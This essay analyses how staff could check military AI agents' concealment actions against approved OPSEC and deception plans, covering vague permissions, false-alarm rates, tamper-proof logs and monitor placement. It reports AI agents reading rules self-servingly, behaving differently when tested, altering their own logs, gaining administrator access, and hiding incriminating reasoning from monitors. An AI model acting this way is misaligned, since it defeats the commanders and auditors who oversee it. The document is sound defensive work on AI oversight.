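The planner can use worked examples to show what an entry means. For the entry on orders, he could write that it covers holding an order for routine traffic, but not deleting the archived copy or sending an order under a false title, because a false title is deception. Examples near the boundary are the most useful, since clear cases, such as encrypting a message, need no explanation.

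*PolicyBank* (2026) offers some evidence that this kind of guidance helps. The system uses feedback to refine an agent's understanding of an imperfect written policy, and stores what it learns about each tool. In its best result, it closed 82 percent of the gap between the agent and a human oracle, the standard for reading the policy correctly. The method needs reliable feedback, which a staff could provide in a rehearsal, but it would be a bad idea for the agent to learn the meaning of "conceal" from mistakes during an operation.

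The planner can also use the examples to test the wording. Two officers could judge the same dozen invented actions independently, and the planner could rewrite any entry on which they disagreed. This might take an afternoon, but it wouldn't help with actions that nobody thought to invent, so the checker also needs a way to handle doubtful cases.

The checker could have a third verdict, "unclear", for vaguely worded plans. The staff would write two records for each vague entry, one narrow and one broad. The checker would pass an action that passed under both records, flag one that failed under both, and return "unclear" and send the action to a person if the results differed. The philosopher Kit Fine proposed a similar treatment in 1975, in which a vague statement is true only if it is true under every acceptable way of making it precise.

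Under the readings in the table, the encrypted order would pass and a person would have to decide on the other two actions. If the planner had specified the audience, the deletion would fail under both readings, and a person would have to decide only on the delayed order. Im recommends dividing customer-service policies in a similar way, by converting each clause into something a program can check against individual events and separating out the parts that are open to interpretation.

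Im's results are evidence against relying on a language model to report when it is unsure, though that would be easier. The judge almost always repeated its verdict, even when it was wrong, so staff who asked it twice and treated a changed verdict as doubt would find very little. The two written readings don't depend on a model's confidence, but they do require the staff to notice that an entry is vague.

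An "unclear" verdict should also come with a reason, because uncertainty about the facts and vague wording need different responses. In one of Im's conversations, a safeguard rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. The full record showed that it was, but the summary given to the safeguard had cut that part off. Looking up the order would have settled the question without any need to interpret the policy.

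The main drawback of the third verdict, "unclear", is that it takes up people's time. If a plan were full of phrases like "Conceal the issuance of orders", the checker would send people so many doubtful actions that it would do little more than forward the agent's log. Counting the "unclear" verdicts in a rehearsal would at least show which entries most need rewriting.

### Who should settle the doubt

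The planner who wrote an entry knows best what he meant, but the commander approved it, so only the commander or someone he has authorized should decide that it covers a doubtful action. The auditor can explain what he would no longer be able to see, but he can't approve the concealment. If the action would hide the planner's own work from the auditor, legal or records staff should advise the commander on what the entry means, instead of the planner. The staff should save each decision as a new worked example so that no one has to decide the same case twice.

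The checker also needs a default while it waits for an answer. A good default would depend on whom the agent may be keeping information from. If the doubt is about a friendly monitor, the monitor should keep access. If it is only about the enemy, as with the delayed order, the concealment could usually continue, because a disclosure to the enemy can't be undone. Always resolving doubt in the agent's favor would be a worse default. Criminal courts in the United States sometimes do this for defendants when a statute is ambiguous, under the rule of lenity, partly because people deserve fair warning before the state punishes them. That reason has little force for an agent, which can ask before it acts and isn't punished by being flagged.

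The agent should not decide for itself what vague wording means, because it may choose whichever reading lets it carry on, as Astra sometimes did in the UK government's tests. It may do this without intending to deceive anyone. If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks, it may come to prefer readings that remove obstacles, much as people do when they interpret expense rules.

One precaution is to make the agent state, before it acts, which entry it relies on and how it reads that entry. This stops it from searching for a justification afterwards. The checker should still apply its own two readings, because a confident explanation from the agent is not evidence of what the commander approved.

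A staff could also look for bias by giving the agent vague duties as well as vague permissions. The duty "Report significant delays" is about as vague as the permission "Conceal the issuance of orders". An agent that reads both broadly may just interpret all instructions that way, and will probably send too many reports. An agent that reads the permission broadly but the duty narrowly is resolving doubt in favor of telling its own side less. The staff would have to mix these cases into ordinary work, because models can behave better when they recognize a test.

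## What happens when the operation moves faster than the plan?

Even a clearly worded plan can go out of date once the operation starts. If a bridge turns out to be damaged, the enemy brings up new listening equipment, or the crossing starts two hours late, some approved measures no longer fit. An agent that keeps to the plan may then expose the force. If it adapts instead, it will hide things in ways nobody has approved, and the checker would flag its sensible changes along with any improper ones.

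### Planning for change

The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect OPSEC to be revised as operations and threats change. For example, new information about how the adversary collects intelligence calls for a new threat analysis, which may show that an approved measure has become useless. Commanders may also depart from the doctrine, according to its preface, when they judge that exceptional circumstances require it.

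In a crisis, the staff has less time to plan, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff consider coordination of the OPSEC plan even more important then, and they still want the planner to go through the whole process. Commanders may use deception once their forces are in combat or about to be attacked, so a force's options for concealment can widen just when the staff has the least time to write them down. The doctrine contains no explicit emergency exception to the rule that each measure needs authority beforehand.

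To change an order quickly, a commander issues an oral or written *fragmentary order*, which covers only the parts that have changed. An order that changes one OPSEC measure might take only a few lines, but people still have to prepare it, understand it and work out what to do. *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* (Perez, 2025) describes small units that have one to two hours to plan after receiving a fragmentary order, compared with the four to eight hours that short planning exercises in Army courses usually allow. An agent could take hundreds of actions in an hour, so even with a fast staff, it would work from an outdated plan for a while.

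### Mission command

The U.S. Army deals with outdated orders through *mission command*, in which a commander explains what he wants to achieve and leaves subordinates to decide how. The Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), which appears to be the current edition, traces the idea to the 19th-century Prussian army. The reasoning is that no plan can cover every possibility, and no single person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle.

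The manual includes an example from the American Civil War. In April 1864, Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up a Confederate army and push as far as he could into enemy country. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan as early as possible. Sherman replied with one six days later.

The *commander's intent* is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. Subordinates follow their orders until they realize that the orders no longer suit the situation. They then have a duty to act on the intent and to report the new situation when they can. They contact the commander first if there is time, but act without waiting if they can't reach him or an opportunity is about to pass. They also have to consider whether a change would disrupt coordination with the rest of the operation.

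How much freedom subordinates get depends on the operation. The U.S. Army lists wet gap crossings, which are crossings of rivers and similar obstacles, among the operations that may need tighter control because many units have to act together in a short time. Even then, it expects subordinates to deal with unexpected problems on their own initiative. The brigade's logistics agent would therefore be working where people have less freedom than usual, but still some.

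### Should an agent have the same freedom?

The reasons for giving people this freedom also apply to agents. An agent that handles supply messages might be the first to notice that the enemy has discovered a convoy route. If it had to wait for a new order before changing how it protected the convoy, people could die in the meantime.

However, mission command depends on competence, mutual trust and a shared understanding of the operation. Soldiers develop these by training and serving together, and commanders give more authority to people whose judgment they have seen. A staff could put an agent through hundreds of rehearsals, more than any officer gets. But the results might not hold for the next version of the model, or in a real operation if the agent had recognized the rehearsals as tests.

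Agents also differ from human subordinates in accountability. Under Army doctrine, subordinates answer to their commander for how they use delegated authority, while the commander remains responsible for what they do. The commander would still be responsible if an agent misused that authority. But a lieutenant who hides an ammunition shortage from his colonel can expect to lose his job, which gives him a reason to be honest that an agent may not have.

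An agent could also misunderstand the commander's intent. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), which proposes a framework for governing military AI agents, warns that an enemy could plant false information to change how an agent interprets a genuine instruction. It suggests writing down what sample instructions mean, then testing whether the agent interprets them that way, even when someone has tampered with the surrounding information. The paper supports the framework only with an invented scenario, so its numerical thresholds are untested, but it would be sensible to try the test on a commander's intent before an operation.

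Mission command combines freedom of action with a duty to report, so it doesn't excuse hiding things from the commander. A subordinate who changes how he hides a convoy from the enemy, and reports the change, is using his initiative. If he conceals the change from his commander, he breaks the duty that makes his freedom acceptable. An agent could therefore be given some freedom to improvise against the enemy without being allowed to hide anything from friendly monitors.

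An agent's improvised concealment from the enemy also needs limits, because suddenly encrypting every routine message could reveal when the river crossing will happen.

### How improvisation affects the flags

Even well-meant improvisation would make the check less useful, because it would add false alarms. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose a force's agents take 10,000 concealment actions a day. Ten of these are redirected against a friendly monitor, and the checker catches eight. The other 9,990 are legitimate, but on an ordinary day the checker flags 5 percent of them because they don't match the plan. When the operation changes and the agents improvise, it flags 20 percent.

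| | Ordinary day | Day of improvisation |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate actions flagged | 5% | 20% |
| False alarms | About 500 | About 2,000 |
| Real cases flagged | 8 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are real | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Review time at two minutes a flag | 17 hours | 67 hours |

On the ordinary day, the checker flags 8 real cases and raises about 500 false alarms, so about 1.6 percent of its flags are real. It catches the same number of real cases on the day of improvisation, but a reviewer would have to read about 250 flags to find one. Better detection would barely help, because even if the checker caught all ten cases that day, only 0.5 percent of its flags would be real.

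For half the flags to be real, the checker could raise only eight false alarms a day, which means flagging less than 0.1 percent of legitimate actions. Stefan Axelsson made a similar argument about computer intrusion detection in 1999. Under his assumptions, a useful system could raise a false alarm on only about one in 100,000 harmless events.

The result depends heavily on how common misuse is, which nobody knows for military agents. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were redirected and the checker caught 80, about 14 percent of flags on the ordinary day would point to real misuse.

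Sorting the flags should help more than improving detection. The checker already records whether a friendly monitor lost sight of something, which happened in all eight real cases in the example. If it happened in only 2 percent of the false alarms, a reviewer who started with those flags on the day of improvisation would have 48 to read, and one in six would be real. This works only if the agents' improvisation mostly affects what the enemy can see. If the agents all switched to encryption keys that the auditor didn't have, the reviewer would have hundreds more false alarms to read first.

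The checker could also group flags with the same cause. One change of route might produce 300 flagged messages that a single decision could settle. But a reviewer who approved the whole group after reading two or three messages might miss one that also hid something from the auditor. An improper method can also spread among agents, as in July 2026, when about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

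### How people respond to false alarms

People often stop responding to alarms that are usually false. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton tested this in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995). Students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, and 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were genuine. About 90 percent of the students responded at a rate that roughly matched the share of genuine alarms, and most of the rest responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

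If staff officers did the same when only 1.6 percent of flags were real, they would investigate fewer than two in every 100. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since the rate is far outside the range of the experiment and officers could correctly dismiss many flags after a glance at the details that come with them.

Reviewers can also miss rare cases even when they are looking for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. At the 30 percent rate, reviewers would miss two or three of the eight real cases that the checker had caught. Reading a log differs from searching images, so reviewers could miss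 more or fewer than that.

Christopher Wickens, Stephen Rice and colleagues (2009) studied warnings of possible midair collisions at five US air traffic control centers, where about 45 percent of warnings were false. Controllers at centers with more false warnings did not seem to ignore real ones or respond to them more slowly. They often acted before the warning came because they were already watching the aircraft. A staff officer usually wouldn't have been following an agent's messages so closely, and would face a much higher share of false alarms. The study is a good reason to let reviewers see the agent's work as well as the flags.

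### Five ways to handle a change

The brigade could respond to unplanned concealment in five ways.

| Response | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block unlisted concealment | The agent can't adapt | Following an old plan may expose the force |
| Allow it and review it later | Staff time after the operation | The harm has already happened, and the review may never take place |
| Approve alternatives in advance | More planning | Covers only changes that someone foresaw |
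| Amend the plan quickly, with approvals that expire | A commander's attention during the operation | The agent may act before the amendment arrives |
| Let the agent improvise, but leave new concealment to a person | Waiting for an answer | Depends on recognizing concealment |

Blocking unapproved concealment is hard to justify when the plan is out of date. If the enemy has learned to recognize an approved measure, an agent that can use nothing else will keep exposing the force. The staff might then switch off the checker to get its work done, which would also remove the protection against redirected concealment. Blocking still makes sense for deletions and for actions that hide something from a friendly monitor, because these can usually wait.

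Approving alternatives in advance gives the agent choices without letting it invent its own. Army planners already prepare *branches*, options for when events take a different course, and communications staffs list backup methods in case the main one fails. For the river crossing, the plan could extend radio silence until the lead company reaches the far bank or until 06:00, whichever comes first. A late start then wouldn't cause a false alarm. The checker should confirm from headquarters' records that the company hasn't crossed.

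Every alternative also makes the plan more permissive. A planner who added one for every possible change could end up approving nearly any concealment, so he should probably add them only for the changes he thinks likely.

If a person had to decide on any new concealment measures, the agent could still improvise in the rest of its work. It could reroute a convoy around a damaged bridge without asking and hide the new route with measures already in the plan, but it would have to ask before using decoy trucks that were not in the plan. The main difficulty is that ordinary changes can also hide things. An agent that moved the convoy to a different supply network might cut off the movement control office without treating this as concealment.

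The agent also needs instructions for when nobody answers. In Sahoo's framework, an agent that misses a scheduled check-in can take only reversible actions until contact resumes. The brigade's agent could hold a message or encrypt it with a key the auditor has, but couldn't delete anything. Sahoo also proposes a budget for actions that are hard to undo. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1, and the agent pauses for permission when the total reaches the commander's limit. This would stop many small actions from adding up to something serious, but the agent could also reach the limit while the brigade is still crossing the river.

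### Allowing first and reviewing later

Hospitals have for years allowed exceptions and reviewed them afterwards. Their computer systems restrict who can open a patient's record, but an emergency doctor may need a record that the rules block. Many systems therefore have an override, often called "break the glass", that opens the record and logs the access. Lillian Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that medical care is too unpredictable for strict access rules, and that in a crisis the need for information comes before privacy. Commanders could make a similar argument about concealment during an operation.

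This approach relies on somebody checking the log. In a draft standard on audit trails for health records, ISO describes log analysis as the primary means of access control in unforeseen and emergency cases. HL7's *Electronic Health Record System Functional Model, Release 2.1.1* (2025), another health computing standard, calls reports of emergency access critical for follow-up.

In practice, there may be far too much to check. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital record system in Norway. In one month, staff overrode the access controls more than 295,000 times, or over 9,500 times a day. About 43 percent of the 12,258 users used the override, and they opened the records of 54 percent of the 99,352 patients with it.

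Rostad and Edsberg concluded that the overrides were too frequent to count as exceptions. They also judged it infeasible to audit the log for misuse, because it was so large and many of the reasons staff gave were standard or uninformative. Nearly all the overrides may have been proper, but this was hard to check from the log. The few informative reasons were still useful for working out how to change the ordinary rules so that staff would need fewer overrides.

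A hospital in Porto had far fewer overrides, because it required them only for genetic reports. Portuguese law allows only certain specialists to access these reports. From May 2009, anyone else who tried to open one saw a warning about the law and the possible consequences, and had to give a reason to continue. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013), in *Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses*, studied the logs from November 2007 to December 2012.

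Before the warning, all 842 attempts by people outside the authorized group succeeded. Of the 5,608 attempts afterwards, people went ahead with 55 percent and gave up on 45 percent. The warning seems to have stopped many people, though the logs don't show whether they were snooping or needed the report for their work. Even with the warning, people outside the authorized group made 91 percent of all attempts. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the access policy might not match how doctors work, so the hospital should review it.

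The reasons people gave may have been true, but they would not help an auditor decide which accesses to investigate. People selected urgency in 40 percent of the overrides, and in another 27 percent they claimed to belong, or to deserve to belong, to the authorized group. One of the three heaviest users claimed membership all 131 times, and another typed 124 times that he or she had requested the patient's exam.

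A warning might also have less effect on an agent than on a doctor, who has a career to lose. Asking the agent for its reasons could make misuse harder to spot, since a language model can write a new, plausible reason every time. The staff would do better to record checkable facts, such as who lost access and which event made the plan outdated.

Both hospital studies support keeping "allow and review later" for rare cases. If an agent's exceptions become routine, the staff should change the plan.

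### Amending the plan during the operation

A quick amendment could use the same form as a fragmentary order. The approving officer would change one of the measure's fields, and the system would record his name, the time of approval and when the approval expires. The commander could let the operations officer on duty approve new ways of hiding things from the enemy, but should keep for himself any decision to hide something from a friendly monitor, just as the Army expects commanders to identify decisions they can't delegate.

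The amendment also has to reach everyone it affects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that some allied forces can't plan and adjust as quickly as US forces, and advise commanders not to set a pace those allies can't match. If an allied battalion shares the crossing, an amendment that the brigade adopts in ten minutes may take much longer to reach that battalion.

An expiry time prevents an emergency permission from becoming permanent. Two hours might be reasonable for a river crossing, with a reminder shortly before the permission expires so that it doesn't lapse at a dangerous moment. If the officer has to renew the same permission several times, the planner should probably add it to the main plan.

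Amendments would reduce false alarms but not eliminate them. In the numerical example, improvisation adds about 1,500 false alarms a day. If amendments and alternatives approved in advance covered 1,400 of them, about 600 false alarms a day would remain from all causes. About 1.3 percent of flags would be real, so the staff would still need to sort them.

Army doctrine also offers a faster method. Where possible, subordinates report what they intend to do, then do it unless the commander refuses. An agent could follow this rule when it hides things from the enemy in ways that are easy to reverse. But the commander's silence means consent only if he has had time to read the report, and he would not have time if agents sent him 2,000 a day.

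### Does late approval mean anything?

A busy officer may approve whatever the agent has already done. The plan would then follow the agent's behavior instead of limiting it, and almost every action would eventually match the plan. This is a serious objection because the officer has good reasons to approve, since the action is over, refusing would create paperwork, and the agent has usually been right before.

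When a plan changes during an operation, time-stamped amendments still show who approved what, and when. Suppose a crossing starts late and the plan doesn't provide for a delay, so permission for radio silence still ends at 04:00. At 04:20 the operations officer extends it until 06:00. The checker should pass the silence from 04:20 onward but keep its flag on the 20 minutes before that. The officer can approve those minutes too, in a separate entry marked as a late approval. The auditor can then see that the agent acted without permission for 20 minutes, even if everyone agrees that it was right to do so.

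This reply is convincing about accountability but much less so about prevention. A time stamp can't recover a deleted file or warn a commander who needed the information an hour earlier. It also doesn't show whether the officer understood the request. A complete record is of limited use if there is too much of it to audit, as with the Norwegian logs.

An auditor can still spot careless approval in the record without reading every entry. If an officer approved 300 separate requests in ten minutes, he averaged two seconds on each. The auditor could also check how many approvals came late and how many requests each officer refused. A low refusal rate doesn't prove carelessness, because the agent may have made good requests.

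To find out, the staff could mix in a few test requests that an officer ought to refuse, such as one to keep a fuel order from the auditor. Airport X-ray machines similarly show screeners false images of weapons. The staff would have to make sure no agent acted on a test request that an officer approved. They should also run most of these tests in rehearsals, because an officer in the middle of a river crossing is already busy reading real requests.

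## What must the checker be able to see, and who may hold the plan?

A checker needs a full record of what the agent did and a full copy of what the commander approved. The record may miss actions that don't pass through the place where the staff installed the checker, and approved measures such as radio silence reduce the evidence that anyone can collect. The copy of the plan may have gaps because commanders often keep deception plans in a separate document that few people are allowed to read.

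### Which actions a checker can examine

An AI agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the software that carries out the model's decisions. The harness may send a request to a tool on another computer, start a program or write directly to a file. A control on one of these routes can't examine actions that take another route.

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) studied how much the placement matters. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decisions can take effect and eight arrangements of controls, including one with no controls, then worked out which paths each arrangement would examine.

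| Where the control sits | Paths examined, out of 15 | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the agent and remote tools | 1 | The full content of each request |
| Gateway that also handles local tools | 3 | The full content of each request |
| Inside the harness | 5 | The inputs to each tool |
| Kernel, the core of the operating system | 13 | File names and network addresses, but no content |

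The counts leave out a few paths that a control would examine only under certain setups. AgentSpec, the rule system described earlier, is a control inside the harness, and on this analysis such controls would examine five paths. Gateways were the largest group among the existing systems that Toyoda and colleagues classified, so narrow coverage seems common.

The researchers tested the analysis by running all eight arrangements on real software. A program replayed the same 15 actions each time, with no language model involved, while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. A gateway combined with controls in the harness examined the seven actions that were tool calls and none of the other eight. ActPlane, a control in the kernel, examined seven of those eight but no tool calls, because it watches only some of the kernel's operations. Between them, the two setups examined 14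 of the 15 actions, though the researchers didn't run them together.

The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table comes from analysis rather than measurement. The study also measured only whether a control examined an action, not whether it reached the right verdict.

For the river crossing, the brigade would need both a kernel control and a gateway. The kernel control could record that the agent deleted the routing log, but couldn't show whether an encrypted message contained the fuel order. The gateway could inspect a request to send the fuel order, but might have no record of the deletion.

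The brigade's staff could also block the paths that the checker can't examine, since a logistics agent probably doesn't need all 15. Before each run, Toyoda and colleagues checked that the control was working by trying an action that it had to refuse. The brigade could do the same before the crossing by having the agent's software try to delete a dummy file.

### Keeping the log away from the agent

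A complete log is of little use if the agent can change it, as some of OpenAI's agents did with their records in July. Toyoda and colleagues treat a control's records as claims and compare them with the output of the kernel sensor, which none of the software under test can select or modify. If a run has no sensor, they label its results self-reported and unverified.

A staff could follow the same principle by immediately copying each log entry to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow existing ones to be changed. Numbering the entries consecutively would make it possible to tell if one was missing. The person who administers the machine shouldn't also run the agent, and the machine shouldn't share accounts with the agent's network, since the July agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The Joint Chiefs of Staff already list backing up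 data to devices off the network as an OPSEC measure, and regularly copying the log to an offline device would fit that measure well.

The log would also be valuable to the enemy, because it would show what the brigade ordered, where the brigade went and what the agent tried to hide. The staff could encrypt the stored copy with a public key, so that only the holder of the matching private key could read it. A vehicle's computer would need only the public key to write entries, so an enemy who captured the computer couldn't read the encrypted entries. But the live checker has to read the entries too, so at least one working system would still hold them in readable form.

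### Measures that remove evidence

Some approved measures remove the independent evidence an auditor would compare with the log. NATO's doctrine on OPSEC and deception, *AJP-3.10.2* (2023), lists switching off the devices that report the positions of aircraft and ships. If the brigade did the same with its trucks, the agent's log might be the only record of where a convoy went. Shredding delivery receipts would remove another source of evidence.

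The brigade can often stop a device from transmitting without stopping it from recording. The trucks' trackers could store their positions for the staff to collect when the convoy returned, unless the risk of capture was too high. Spending records may be another source of evidence, because they are harder to hide lawfully. NATO notes that concealing budgetary transactions may break national law in some member states.

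Approved silence also makes gaps in the log less suspicious. If the agent has orders to send nothing for 12 hours, an auditor who finds no messages from that period can't tell whether the agent obeyed or someone lost the entries. An hourly entry recording that the agent had sent nothing would help the auditor tell the difference.

An auditor may not be able to fill the gaps from the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information, although the evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. Such control wouldn't affect the checker's verdicts, but it would make it harder for the auditor to work out why the agent acted as it did. The auditor should still keep the written reasoning, since an admission of misuse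 would be useful evidence, but shouldn't give much weight to an innocent explanation.

### Why the plan may be out of reach

Under the *need-to-know* rule, a person may see a secret only if he has a security clearance and needs the secret for his work. An archived instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff makes the originator of joint information responsible for getting it to every agency with a valid need-to-know. An auditor could claim such a need, but the people whose plan he wanted to check would decide whether he had it.

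A *compartment* is a set of information that people may see only if they have been specifically approved, even if they already have the right clearance. Ordinary OPSEC measures are poorly suited to compartments because the units that carry out the measures have to know about them. NATO, for example, wants all staff to receive the list of information to protect. Giving a checker the ordinary OPSEC plan should therefore add little risk.

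Deception plans are much more restricted. Under the U.S. Army's deception manual, *FM 3-13.4* (2019), the plan goes in an appendix separate from the OPSEC plan, usually with at least the same classification as the operation plan it supports. A headquarters two levels up approves it, and only a limited number of people review it. NATO describes deception planning as often compartmentalized and allows the plan to go in a separate fragmentary order. Cover also has its own plan, which a checker might not have.

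Suppose a deception plan approves messages about false convoys for the river crossing. A checker that has only the OPSEC plan will flag them as unlisted concealment. If the deception officer tells the reviewer to ignore the flag, the reviewer can guess that a deception is under way. If the officer says nothing, the reviewer can't tell the approved messages from ones the agent invented.

Giving the checker every plan would prevent that false alarm, but would put the force's secrets in one place. A spy who broke in would learn what the brigade was hiding, from whom, and which of its visible activities were false. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise staffs to protect the planning process itself, because an adversary who learns of a plan early enough can defeat it before the staff finishes it. A checker that held several operations' plans would be an even more attractive target.

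Some of the check can run without access to any secret plan, because certain prohibitions apply whatever the plan contains. For example, the U.S. Army bans deceiving Congress, the public and the news media, and *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024) reports a similar ban in Marine Corps doctrine. If the brigade's agent sent a false convoy schedule to a congressional office, a checker could confidently flag it, since no secret plan could properly have approved it. The Army also requires further legal review before a deception deliberately targets anyone outside the enemy's military decision-making, so the checker could send other false messages to outsiders straight to the lawyers.

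### Checking against a plan that few people may read

One solution is to put a human reviewer inside the compartment. The Army already requires its deception officers to identify and isolate information that a deception produces, so that the commander's own staff doesn't mistake it for fact. A reviewer of the agent's work could do something similar, such as making sure that the false convoys didn't appear as real ones in movement control's records.

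The deception officer would be a poor choice of reviewer, because he would be judging his own operation. NATO similarly advises deception staff not to take responsibility for detecting enemy deception, because this could confuse and undermine their own work. The reviewer should probably report to the auditor rather than to the deception officer, which means trusting one more person with the secret. A brigade may also struggle to find a reviewer. At division level and below, the Army generally considers the information operations officer best suited to run deception, so one officer may already be doing two jobs.

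Another option is to seal the plan before the operation and open it at the audit. A sealed envelope would work, but with a cryptographic *hash function* the staff can keep the plan and the auditor can still detect later changes. The function turns a file into a short string of characters, often called a fingerprint. Changing one word of the file changes the fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can practically write a different file that has the same fingerprint.

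The deception officer would add a long random number to the signed plan, compute the fingerprint and give only the fingerprint to the auditor, who would record the time. At the audit, the officer would hand over the plan and the number, and the auditor would compute the fingerprint again to check that it matches. Without the random number, someone who guessed the wording of a short plan could confirm the guess by computing its fingerprint.

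If the fingerprints match, nobody has rewritten the plan to fit what the agent did. But the staff could have sealed several versions and opened only the most convenient one, so the auditor should number every sealed plan and amendment and ask to see them all. The seal also doesn't prevent misuse during the operation, and the audit could be postponed indefinitely if nobody sets a date. The Army requires each deception to have a termination plan that covers when to release information about the deception, and the staff could set the audit date in that plan.

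The third option is a program that holds the deception plan, compares an action with it and returns only a verdict. Unlike a sealed plan, the program can be used during the operation, and the person checking an action doesn't need to read the plan. However, each verdict reveals something about the plan. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility from about a million ($2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$), so a person who could submit invented actions might reconstruct much of the plan. The program should accept only actions from the protected log and limit who receives its verdicts.

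A bare verdict is also hard to challenge, because an outside auditor who saw only "approved" couldn't tell a sound verdict from a mistake. The program could be consistently wrong, as the airline's baggage gate usually was, so people inside the compartment would have to test it on invented actions before the operation.

These methods work better together. For the false convoys, the ordinary checker would find no matching OPSEC measure and send the action to the program inside the compartment. The ordinary reviewer would get the same "referred" notice whether or not a deception plan existed. The program would save the result for the audit if it found a match, and otherwise alert the reviewer inside the compartment, who could go to the commander. The auditor would hold the plan's fingerprint from the start and read the plan later.

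The weak point is the reviewer's availability. If the only person allowed to read an alert is asleep or out of contact, the false messages may continue for hours. The brigade would need a deputy with the same access, or would have to hold unmatched deceptive messages until the reviewer responded.

### When an agent helps write the plan

These arrangements all assume that the plan is independent of the agent, but the agent may have helped write it. AI agents already help with military planning in COA-GPT and Agent Network, and drafting a list of OPSEC measures from a standard template would probably be easier.

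Suppose the brigade's logistics agent drafts the plan for the river crossing and includes the entry "Delete routing data once deliveries are complete". An officer approves the entry because it seems a sensible way to protect the routes. When the agent later deletes the routing log, the checker may allow it because the deletion matches a measure in the approved plan.

This can happen without the agent intending it. A model that treats deleting old files as good security may suggest deletion in a draft of the plan and then delete files during the operation. The plan and the action would match because they came from the same tendency. A checker that used the same model to interpret the plan might share that tendency.

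People, including OPSEC planners, also help write rules they later have to follow. Once a commander approves an agent's draft, the measures have his authority, he is accountable for them, and he has had a chance to remove any he dislikes.

Approval does much less to correct omissions in the draft. An officer can cross out a bad entry, but he has to notice that an entry is missing before he can add it. If the agent omitted the auditor from the list of friendly monitors, or left out the two-hour limit on moving convoys, the draft might still look complete. An agent can also produce 40 well-written measures in a minute, which makes a careful reading less likely.

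The *guardscope* study had a similar problem with its list of 15 paths. The researchers and two AI models proposed separate lists, reviewed each other's and agreed on a final version, so AI models helped write a standard for measuring controls on AI agents. Toyoda and colleagues disclose this and say that people checked the models' work. The tests with the kernel sensor provided evidence that didn't depend on the models' judgment, but only for four paths. A path that both the researchers and the models overlooked wouldn't be on the list.

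A staff could borrow the idea of separate lists by having the planner write down the main measures and limits before seeing the agent's draft, then compare the two. People should write the list of friendly monitors and the "kept from" fields themselves, since mistakes in them could let the agent hide things from its own side. Having a different model write the draft might help a little, though models trained on similar material may make similar suggestions.

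The draft should also go to someone whose job is to find fault with it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider supporting OPSEC a core function of a *red team*, a group that challenges a staff's assumptions and looks for unintended consequences. The team usually considers how an adversary would respond to the plan. For an agent's draft, it could also ask which entries would let the agent keep something from the commander or the auditor.

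Each record could show whether a person or an agent proposed it. If the checker passed 300 concealment actions and 240 of them relied on two entries that the agent had written, the auditor would know to review those two entries first. Amendments made during the operation should carry the same label, because an agent that asks the duty officer for a change will probably supply the wording too.
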